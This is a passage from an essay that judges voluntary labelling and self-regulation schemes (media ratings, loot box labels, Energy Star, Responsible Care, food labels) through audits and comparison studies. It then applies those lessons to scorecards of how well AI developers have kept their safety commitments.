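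Another study, *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, avoided that problem by having its own researchers score 855 of the highest-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found that ratings became more lenient only for violence. Films that would once have received an R for violence increasingly received a PG-13. Explicit sex rose above its pre-ratings level only in R films. This conflicts with the Harvard finding that sex had also increased in PG and PG-13 films, perhaps because the samples and measures differed. Both studies found that violence had increased in PG-13 films.

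Studios gain a lot from a PG-13, which lets teenagers in without a parent. Piepenburg counts 2,896 films with that rating since 1995, which took nearly half of all ticket sales, while 4,883 R-rated films took 27 percent. Expensive action films depend on teenagers and usually contain violence, so leniency about violence is worth more to studios than leniency about sex. But American parents may also object more to sex than to violence. The studies don't establish whether the board was serving studios' interests or following the public's views.

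### What game boxes left out

The ESRB assigns each game an age rating and descriptors for the box, such as "violence" or "strong language". *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (Haninger and Thompson, 2004) examined 396 console games rated T, for teenagers. According to GameSpot's *Study*, 94 percent of these games had a descriptor for violence, 15 percent for sexual themes, 14 percent for profanity and 2 percent for tobacco, alcohol or drugs.

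They then played a random sample of 81 games for at least an hour each. *Game Content Ratings Criticized* (Jenkins, 2004) reported that almost half contained something, such as profanity or sexual themes, that could have earned a descriptor but was not listed on the box. Thompson, Haninger and Karen Tepichin repeated the exercise with a random quarter of the 147 M-rated games for then-current consoles. The Harvard Gazette (2006) reported that a descriptor was a good sign that players would encounter that content, but that many games also contained material their boxes did not mention.

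The researchers could have missed material in a long game, so the true share of incomplete boxes may be higher. But the ESRB never meant its descriptors to list everything. It chooses them in relation to the age rating, and a few swear words in a game already rated for teenagers may not seem worth mentioning. The "almost half" therefore measures how often boxes fall short of a full description, and is weak evidence that anyone cheated. The ESRB's fines and recalls for publishers who conceal content also could not prevent an omission if the board itself chose to leave a descriptor off.

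The board was most thorough in labeling violence, the subject of the 1993 hearing that led to its creation. Violence was also the selling point of many games, so disclosing it on the box did publishers little harm.

### Loot boxes

A loot box is an in-game purchase whose contents are random. Many games depend on income from loot boxes, which critics compare to gambling. In April 2020 the North American and European rating bodies began adding the words "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)" to games that contain them. The label also appears in Google's Play Store, where ratings come from a questionnaire that the publisher fills in.

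Leon Xiao, a lawyer who studies loot boxes, downloaded 100 Play Store games that he found to contain them. Of these, 71 had no loot box label, according to *Lawyer claims lack of compliance by game makers for labels on games* (2023). The main reason he gave was that the rating bodies had not applied the label to older games. Some of the 71 therefore complied with the rules, but a parent could not have known that from the store page.

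Xiao also compared the ESRB's labels with those of PEGI, its European counterpart. By one count, 60.6 percent of the games that one body labeled lacked the other's label, though a more lenient count gave a much lower figure. The two bodies used the same wording for the same feature, so any real disagreement meant that one of them was wrong.

In a later study he checked the console makers' own stores. Microsoft's store correctly labeled 89.1 percent of games with loot boxes, Sony's 70.3 percent and Nintendo's 54.2 percent, compared with 29 percent on Google Play. All four companies can remove a game that breaks their rules, so the differences suggest that accuracy depends more on whether a company uses that power than on whether it has it. The console stores also sell far fewer games, which makes checking easier.

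Compliance was worse in advertisements, which must mention loot boxes under British and EU rules. Xiao found 188 advertisements for 63 games with loot boxes on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and only 11 percent gave proper notice. With TikTok included, the figure was 7 percent, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds most social media ads ignore loot box label requirements*.

In 2022 the British government decided not to bring loot boxes under gambling law, but warned that it might legislate if the industry did not protect players. A year later the industry's trade body published eleven principles and gave companies twelve months to put them into effect. Xiao's *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation on the Apple App Store* followed popular iPhone games over time and found both non-compliance and a lack of enforcement. The models of self-regulation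 predict this result when a government accepts a promise and nobody is responsible for checking it.

### Fifteen invented products

Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances, used to rely largely on manufacturers' own figures. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested it by setting up four fake companies and applying for labels for 20 products that did not exist. The programme certified 15, rejected two and never replied about three. The certified products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Two of the fake companies received inquiries from real buyers, who had found them on the programme's list of partners.

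Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products in the sting. The safeguard worked in two of these cases because the programme itself had chosen the verifying firm. In another, the investigators declared that their product met an ozone safety standard, and nobody confirmed it.

Officials replied that tests on products already in shops and complaints from competitors kept real manufacturers honest. The GAO had not examined those controls, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many real refrigerators used more electricity than their labels claimed, but they show that a dishonest company could easily have gotten the label.

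The programme changed its rules within a year. Since 2011, an accredited laboratory has had to test each product and an independent certifier has had to approve it before it can carry the label. Certifiers also retest a sample of models every year, and a product that fails can lose its label. These rules would have kept the fictitious alarm clock from getting the label, because a laboratory needs a real product to test.

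### What apps say they collect

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect. Google added a similar section to its app store in 2022. In both stores the developer fills in the form, and an outsider can check it by installing the app and watching its internet traffic.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined iPhone apps whose labels declared that they collected no data. About four in five contained at least one tracker library, which is ready-made code from another company that gathers data about users. More than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company the first time they were opened. Some of these labels may not have been false, since Apple lets developers leave out some kinds of data, but users would hardly expect an app with such a label to contact a tracking company.

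Google's labels were no more accurate. In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis and colleagues (2024) used an automated system to compare the behaviour of almost 5,000 Android apps with their labels, and found that 81 percent misrepresented what they collected or shared. Tracker libraries were the most common source of the discrepancies, so some developers may not have known what their own apps were sending. But in 41 percent of cases the researchers traced a discrepancy to the app's core code, where ignorance is a much weaker excuse.

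Of all the labels here, these had the least checking before release, and the undisclosed data was often worth money to advertisers.

### Whether checking is enough

Labels were most accurate where accuracy did the producer little harm. Networks got age ratings right but left off the content letters that might worry advertisers. The ESRB nearly always labeled violence, but labels for loot boxes, which bring in money, were often missing. The film board maintained its standards for sex better than its standards for violence. These cases are only loosely comparable, because a missing loot box label may be a publisher's mistake, while a lenient film rating is a board's decision. Still, a rating body's good record on one kind of content does not reliably predict its record on another.

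Outside checking by itself has a mixed record. Kunkel's team published its results in 1998, but the industry's board didn't begin regular spot checks until 2020. Those checks carry no stated penalty. The groups that run them ask a network to change a rating, and can refer a disagreement to the full board, on which media companies are strongly represented. Xiao's findings on the Play Store were already public when he found advertisers ignoring the loot box rules.

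Publicity can still work without a fine, as it probably did in the FTC's undercover tests. That may be because the FTC repeated the tests every year or two. An academic audit usually happens once, and the company has little reason to expect another.

Energy Star's reform is stronger because the check comes before the label. A manufacturer that fails the test can't use the label, which is itself a sanction. This should reduce error most where companies benefit from concealment. But none of these studies measured the same label by the same method before and after a sanction was introduced, so the size of the effect is unknown.

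### What outsiders can inspect

Every audit of a real product in this section required having the product. Without asking the publisher, Haninger and Thompson could buy a game and play it, and Xiao could download one.

Outsiders can check some AI promises in the same way. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it refuses a dangerous request. If the developer releases the weights, researchers can also examine the model itself, much as hobbyists took apart *San Andreas*.

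People outside the company cannot see whether staff tested the model before release or only afterwards, how well the company guards its weights, or what an unreleased model did while employees were using it. Even a published report has this weakness. A player will eventually hear profanity that a game's box doesn't mention, but someone reading a safety report has no similar way to discover that it left out a worrying test result. Scorecards that count what developers disclose have the same limit, because they can record a missing section but not a missing result.

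The app figures are a poor forecast for AI. Millions of apps come from developers of every size, some of whom misunderstood the form, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Each of these companies has lawyers, safety staff, and employees who might object to a false report. Auditing six companies thoroughly would also be far easier than auditing an app store, if the companies gave auditors access.

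The external auditors that the companies promised in September 2026 could provide that access, but each company hires its own auditor. In the Energy Star sting, verification worked when the programme chose the verifier. A government could also use the GAO's method to test the auditors, by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether they find that ability.

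## Product programmes: members compared with non-members, and uptake compared with targets

An audit can reveal whether a label is accurate. To learn whether joining a scheme changes how a company behaves, researchers compare members with companies that stayed out. This requires a scheme that only part of an industry has joined, and a record of conduct that does not come from the scheme itself. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, meets both conditions. Only some chemical companies belong to it, and American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the government whether or not their owners are members.

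### A velvet glove

Responsible Care began in Canada. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole chemical industry (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). The Canadian producers' association had written a one-page statement of principles in 1979, but several members balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared a judge might use it as a standard of care after an accident. In 1984, the year of the Bhopal gas leak, the association made signing a condition of membership, hoping that voluntary action would forestall restrictive laws.

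The American association adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 percent to about 15 percent. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes the American version as six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed actions without setting targets for results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction" without naming an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

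Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one, and a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The Canadian programme went further by introducing external verification in 1994 and asking one member to leave for not carrying out the public outreach requirements. Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. But there was no comparison group, and government reporting rules and legal limits on some substances also pushed emissions down, so Moffet and colleagues credit the programme with only part of the fall.

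### Dirtier members, slower progress

King and Lenox did have a comparison group. They followed 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The plants reported how many pounds of each chemical they released. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treats a smaller spill as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

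They then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release in that year, and compared:

relative emissions = weighted emissions − emissions expected for the plant's size and branch

A plant with a positive score is dirtier than its peers. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and the firm improves when its score falls from one year to the next.

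The firms that joined were larger, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students in New York which companies they recognised. Members were also dirtier than their peers and worked in dirtier branches of the industry, which is the pattern adverse selection would produce. This pattern did not get worse over time. Firms that joined after 1990 resembled the existing members, and clean firms did not leave to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

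The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members by drawing critics' attention to firms that had not joined.

The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that membership had no benefit. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and others was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than others in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But no version of the analysis showed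 members improving faster.

### Correcting for who joins

A simple comparison of members with non-members mixes the programme's effect with differences between the firms that join and those that don't. The programme will look worse than it is if firms join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help or protection from scrutiny, and better than it is if they join because they were about to cut pollution anyway.

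In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the two. A firm joins as a whole, but each plant has its own pollution, so they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. Suppose Dow faces pressure from regulators and neighbours at a plant in New Jersey. It has to clean up there anyway, so joining costs it less, and when it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on the Louisiana plant, so if that plant gets cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is the likely cause. Economists call such an outside influence an instrument. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used others too, including whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

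The data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction, members' plants released considerably more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants, even after allowing for size, location and the previous year's pollution. The correction removed about four-fifths of that gap. The remaining increase of about 5 percent was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so even the most favourable estimate is a very small reduction.

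The increase was larger in several specifications. Members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to similar plants, while the average for all plants was falling by 6 percent a year. If joining caused the rise, it cancelled about a year of the usual decline. The 7 percent figure is significant only by a loose test, so it does not establish on its own that the programme made pollution worse. But with more plants in the data, the same two economists later estimated that members raised their pollution by about 16 percent on average.

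The method's weak point is its assumption that a technique a firm develops at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. If Dow took a technique from New Jersey to Louisiana, the analysis would credit the programme with an improvement that Dow would have made anyway. That error would probably make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, but the study still found no benefit.

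Participation led the dirtiest plants to cut their pollution slightly, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members, while cleaner plants slackened their efforts. But the cuts were statistically significant for only about 1 percent of members.

### Fewer accidents

The same programme did much better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data for 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. These were serious accidents, which killed at least one person or put three in hospital (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*).

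That estimate came from instrumental variables. The study also used matching, which pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that was equally likely to join, based on measured characteristics. Matching showed a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. But matching can only account for recorded characteristics, so the paired plants may still differ in ways that affect accidents. For example, cautious managers may have both joined the programme and run safer plants, or firms with dangerous processes may have joined for protection. Instruments can deal with these unrecorded differences, but only if the instrument affects accidents solely through membership. Both methods showed a reduction, so the safest conclusion is that the programme prevented some accidents, though how many is quite uncertain.

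The results may differ partly because accidents and toxic releases harm different people. An explosion can destroy the company's own equipment, kill its own workers and make the news, so a manager has good reason to copy a safer method from another member. Toxic releases within legal limits mostly harm people outside the company. Plant managers may also have put most effort into the codes meant to prevent another accident like Bhopal.

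The industry got some of the protection it wanted. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis and less after the industry set up its programme. A company could benefit from this protection without cutting its emissions.

There is no comparable sample of AI developers. Comparing the seven companies that signed first at the White House in 2023 with the eight that joined that September would raise the same self-selection problem, and there is no equivalent of the release reports to resolve it.

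### Outside certification

Government rules covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent, accredited auditors. It launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete audits of their headquarters and a sample of plants. Members must renew the certificate every three years.

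Third-party certification was the safeguard that critics had asked for. If it worked, members' emissions should have fallen faster after 2005, relative to the change at other chemical plants over the same years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity.

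The most likely explanation is what the auditors checked. Energy Star's laboratories test the product itself, but Responsible Care's auditors check only that a company has a system for setting environmental goals, assessing its progress and making corrections, so a company with modest goals can pass. In September 2026, six AI companies agreed to open their internal controls to outside auditors. Those controls are more like a management system than a product measurement such as a refrigerator's electricity use.

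Two other explanations are more favourable to certification. By 2005 the law already required most of what the programme asked for, which left little for auditors to add. Serious accidents are also so rare that the data might not show a modest improvement. The evidence is better for ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management on which the association modelled its certificates. Vidovic and colleagues point to two careful studies in which certified factories cut their pollution more than others. Responsible Care required certification of every member, though, while those factories chose to seek it, perhaps because they expected to do well.

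### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Weak checks did more visible damage among websites. In the 2000s many sites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that sold certifications. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, compared a list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. That service used automated visits to identify sites that installed unwanted software or sent spam to people who gave an email address.

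Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it (5.4 percent compared with about 2.5 percent). Simple sites with nothing to sell rarely seek a seal and rarely do harm, but the gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

This measures adverse selection more cleanly than the chemical data do, because SiteAdvisor rated every site the same way and had no connection with the seal. The seal mainly certified that a site followed its own published privacy policy, so a poor rating isn't evidence that a certified site broke TRUSTe's rules. A site could announce that it would share email addresses and then do so, though few visitors would have understood the seal that way. Nearly 95 percent of certified sites were safe, so most companies that bought the seal were not hiding anything.

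Edelman found no such problem with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more closely. In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it advertised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

### Promises under inspection

The comparisons so far treat government pressure as fixed. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines how that pressure affects promises, using American factories subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

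Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent a repeat. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself from then on. Short and Toffel studied which of these companies later improved their compliance.

Companies were more likely to follow through on their promises when inspectors closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through when they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. The EPA sometimes made such threats by singling out an industry, offering lenient treatment to companies that audited themselves, and warning that it would pursue the rest. Companies with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through, which limits how useful self-policing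 can be for the firms that regulators most want to reform.

The economic models would predict the result on inspection, since inspectors raise the chance of detecting noncompliance. Inspecting rivals also helps, because a company that spends money on compliance is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors cannot save money by not complying.

The result on threats is harder to reconcile with the models, which assume that firms care only about profit. Under that assumption, a threat can give a firm a reason to comply but can't take one away. Short and Toffel argue that people in companies also comply because they think they ought to, and that enforcement can strengthen or weaken this motive. A manager who audits a plant because of an official's threat may come to see the audit as something done only to satisfy the official, and so have little reason to continue once the official is satisfied.

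The same result could arise without any change in motive, because a threat changes which companies make the promise. Most companies that promise without being threatened already meant to improve. A threat also brings in companies that would rather have done nothing, and these will follow through less often, even if the threat makes each of them behave somewhat better than it otherwise would have. Short and Toffel could not assign threats at random, so their data cannot fully separate the two explanations. An earlier paper of theirs, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that factories were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or other enforcement, so pressure does bring in promises.

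Under either explanation, the number of companies that sign under threat predicts their conduct poorly. This complicates the claim that threats help, which combines two effects. A threat can get an industry to start a scheme, and continued inspection can get it to comply, but a threat alone may leave the scheme full of reluctant members. Hollywood's 1930 code and the first comics code both had this problem.

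The nuclear power industry has successfully combined self-regulation with inspection. Its operators' institute reviews members' plants, backed by a federal regulator that can close them. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The factories in Short and Toffel's study promised to obey a law that already applied to them, and inspectors could punish them whether or not they made the promise. Most voluntary labels and AI commitments cover matters that no inspector has the right to examine, so self-policing should be weaker there than in the study.

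### A green tick for Froot Loops

Labelled products are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how food companies would behave without the label. Smart Choices is the clearest example of this problem. A group of large food companies, including Kellogg's, Kraft, PepsiCo and Unilever, launched the programme in the United States in the summer of 2009. Products that met its nutrition criteria could carry a green tick on the front of the pack, and companies paid up to $100,000 a year to take part.

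That September, the New York Times article *For Your Health, Froot Loops* reported that the tick had appeared on Froot Loops, a breakfast cereal that is about 41 percent sugar by weight. Kellogg's had followed the programme's rules, since a serving contained 12 grams of sugar, exactly the limit for cereals. The president of the programme's board, a professor of nutrition, defended the choice by saying that cereal was better for a child than a doughnut.

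The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already written to the programme in August to say it would watch the effect on shoppers. On 20 October it announced it would examine labels on the front of packs and act against misleading ones. Connecticut's attorney general opened an investigation the same month. On 23 October the programme suspended operations and never resumed them.

Smart Choices had wide coverage for a new scheme and, as far as anyone found, full compliance. Someone counting ticks on packages in September 2009 would have judged it a success. But it failed because the companies and their advisers had set the standard so that a sugary cereal could pass. The FDA's threat worked fast, partly because the agency already had power over misleading food labels and needed no new law. The companies also could not argue that the tick would withstand scrutiny.

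### Australia's stars and the 70 percent target

Australia and New Zealand have tried the opposite arrangement, in which governments write the standard and companies decide whether to use it. Since 2014 manufacturers have been able to print a Health Star Rating on packaged food. They calculate the rating, from half a star to five, from the product's nutrients. In 2020 the two countries' food ministers set targets for the share of intended products that would carry the stars. They also agreed to consider making the system compulsory if companies missed the final target, according to Health Star Rating's *Uptake reports and targets*.

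| Deadline | Target | Official count in Australia | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| November 2024 | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| November 2025 | 70% | 39% | 31 points |

SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reported the first two official counts, and *Ministers move to mandate Health Star Ratings* (Food & Drink Business, 2026) reported the last. In New Zealand, uptake rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 (Castles, *Health star ratings step closer to becoming mandatory on packaged foods*, 2026).

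Companies were adding stars, but more slowly than the targets rose, so the gap widened. An independent count in the George Institute's *Mandatory Health Star Ratings now on the agenda* (2025) put uptake at 37 percent in 2025, five years after ministers set the targets, down from a peak of 40 percent in 2019.

The threat was public, dated and tied to a number. It became more concrete in July 2024, when ministers responded to the missed first target by asking the regulator, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), to start preparing for a compulsory system (Health Star Rating (2025)). The threat still failed to bring companies in, probably because the law would have required the same thing as the voluntary scheme. In the earlier example of eight firms, heading off the law was worthwhile because the voluntary programme cost much less. But a company that doesn't want to put one and a half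 stars on its biscuits gains nothing by doing so early to avoid a law that would make it do so later. It does better to wait and sell them unlabeled in the meantime. The target also applied to the whole industry, so one company's labels could barely affect whether it was met.

On 13 February 2026, ministers found that low uptake had limited the system's effectiveness and "undermined consumer trust", and asked FSANZ to prepare a proposal to write the stars into the food standards code. FSANZ must hold two rounds of public consultation and report back to ministers before they make a final decision, so Food Processing's *Health Star Ratings set to become regulated in Australia and NZ* (2026) overstated the decision by announcing that the system "will now become mandatory". The stars were on the ministers' agenda again on 4 December, according to Food Processing's *Food Ministers' Meeting in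 December* (2026).

An uptake count is good evidence about coverage. The Australian count gave ministers a public, agreed figure, which left the industry little room to dispute that it had missed the target. The count cannot show why uptake changed, because nobody knows how many companies would have added stars without the threat.

An uptake count also treats every label as equal. Companies have often put stars on products that score well and left them off products that score badly, according to The George Institute's *Health leaders push for mandatory Health Star Ratings* (2026). Suppose two countries both report 39 percent uptake. In one, stars appear on both high- and low-scoring products, so a shopper comparing cereals will sometimes see a low score. In the other, stars appear only on the highest-scoring 39 percent of products, so the shopper never sees a low score. The count would rank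 the two schemes as equals, though the second works mostly as advertising.

The count also does not measure what people eat, or whether manufacturers cut sugar to earn another star. A compulsory rule would help researchers study both. Low-scoring products that now go unlabeled would have to show their stars, and researchers could compare their recipes and sales before and after the rule took effect.

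## Scorecards of what AI developers disclosed

Researchers have judged most AI promises from paperwork, by collecting what the companies publish about themselves and giving marks for it.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the White House text, and checked whether a company's public documents showed that it had done what the phrase describes. They used only material the company had released by the end of 2024, so press reports and leaks did not affect its score.

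One indicator covers the White House commitment to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. To earn the point, a company had to state publicly that it restricts access to the weights specifically, not just to data or code. The researchers read each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and ran an automated search for anything they had missed. Two of them then scored the company separately, each citing a source and a quotation. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that got the point. Anthropic did not, because its Responsible Scaling Policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they cover the weights. Anthropic is very unlikely to let any employee copy its most valuable files, so the zero probably reflects an omission in its public statements.

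The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring required considerable judgment. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent) and Anthropic had 24, so one disputed indicator could erase OpenAI's lead. Apple came last with four points (13 percent). The average was 53 percent in the longer version of the paper and 52 percent in the abstract Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

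| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they make no sound or images |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five reported tests for severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two showed that their trust and safety teams have real authority |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared unpublished information with the government |
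| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every risk that the text lists |
| Society's large problems | 35% | Nobody met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The watermark scores are inflated because Wang and colleagues gave all four points by default to companies with no audio or image models. Apple's entire score came from those four points. Leaving out the default points would lower the overall average only to about 50 percent. Weight security has two figures because the paper's abstract counts Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while a later table gives it full marks. Weight security ranks last among the commitments with either figure.

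Companies can reasonably object to that result. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and only the commitment on model reports required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept both points, but note that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so others could disclose as much. That answer is fair for a statement that only certain staff can access the weights, which would help a thief very little, but it would be weak if the researchers had asked for details of the defences. The need for secrecy also cannot explain the low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since such a programme works only if outsiders know about it.

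### Why the first signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before they were scored. Apple had only five months, so lack of time is a more plausible explanation for its score.

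The scores suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business. They are about developers of very powerful models, and several of the September signatories mainly do something else. Scale AI, for example, tests other companies' models as a business, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because it had not described any tests of its own. A low score for such a company is weak evidence that it broke a promise.

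Six of the July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, and they averaged 74 percent. The other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37 percent, about the same as the weakest of the September group. This suggests that being a large developer mattered more than signing early. Forum membership itself counted as sharing information and earned two of the 30 available points, but that explains at most seven percentage points of the 34-point gap. The forum also publishes guidance on carrying out safety commitments, and its members have the staff to write long documents.

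Nobody scored these companies before they signed, so the gap cannot show that signing changed anyone's conduct. Some of the credit was for work that predated the commitments. For example, Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, for which the researchers cited a 2019 document. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after any such commitment, what they did because of it. Others would then at least have a claim to examine.

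### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. Four companies joined the original 16 after the summit, making 20. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, six have published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve have frameworks, including ten of the original 16.

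In March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) added nine policies to the three it had already analysed. The total was still twelve that December. The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to meet it, but no others followed later. In July 2026, 17 months after the date they had accepted, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework.

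Companies had agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the twelve published frameworks. Those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Eleven of the twelve covered the security of model weights, the subject on which companies did worst in the White House scoring. The two results are compatible because most of the frameworks came out after Wang and colleagues had finished collecting documents, and because a framework can promise security without giving evidence of it.

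The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published its own ratings in February 2025. It concluded that the signatories had fallen short, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

The most thorough grading came from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere, in last place, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

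Marks are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of accidents behind them. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its rivals would score 54 percent, three times the median. The companies' best commitments, taken together, were therefore much stronger than those of any one company. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

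G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The score may simply mean that G42 took good advice, but graders helping to write what they grade is a familiar problem from the older schemes.

Scores hardly changed in late 2025. In July, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent and Meta 22, up from 14 a year earlier, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Both scored one point lower in December. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Anthropic's December score of 34 percent applies to a policy it replaced in February 2026.

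### Grades into 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has a broader scorecard. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table covers the five American-owned companies over a year, with earlier figures from the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

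| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | 0.65 (F) |

DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-.

Four of the five companies in the table scored higher than a year before, though OpenAI's grade had slipped since December. The Future of Life Institute also found that the same four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, which the reviewers considered a serious retreat. The overall score is an average, so a company can raise it by publishing more tests while withdrawing the promise that would have constrained it most.

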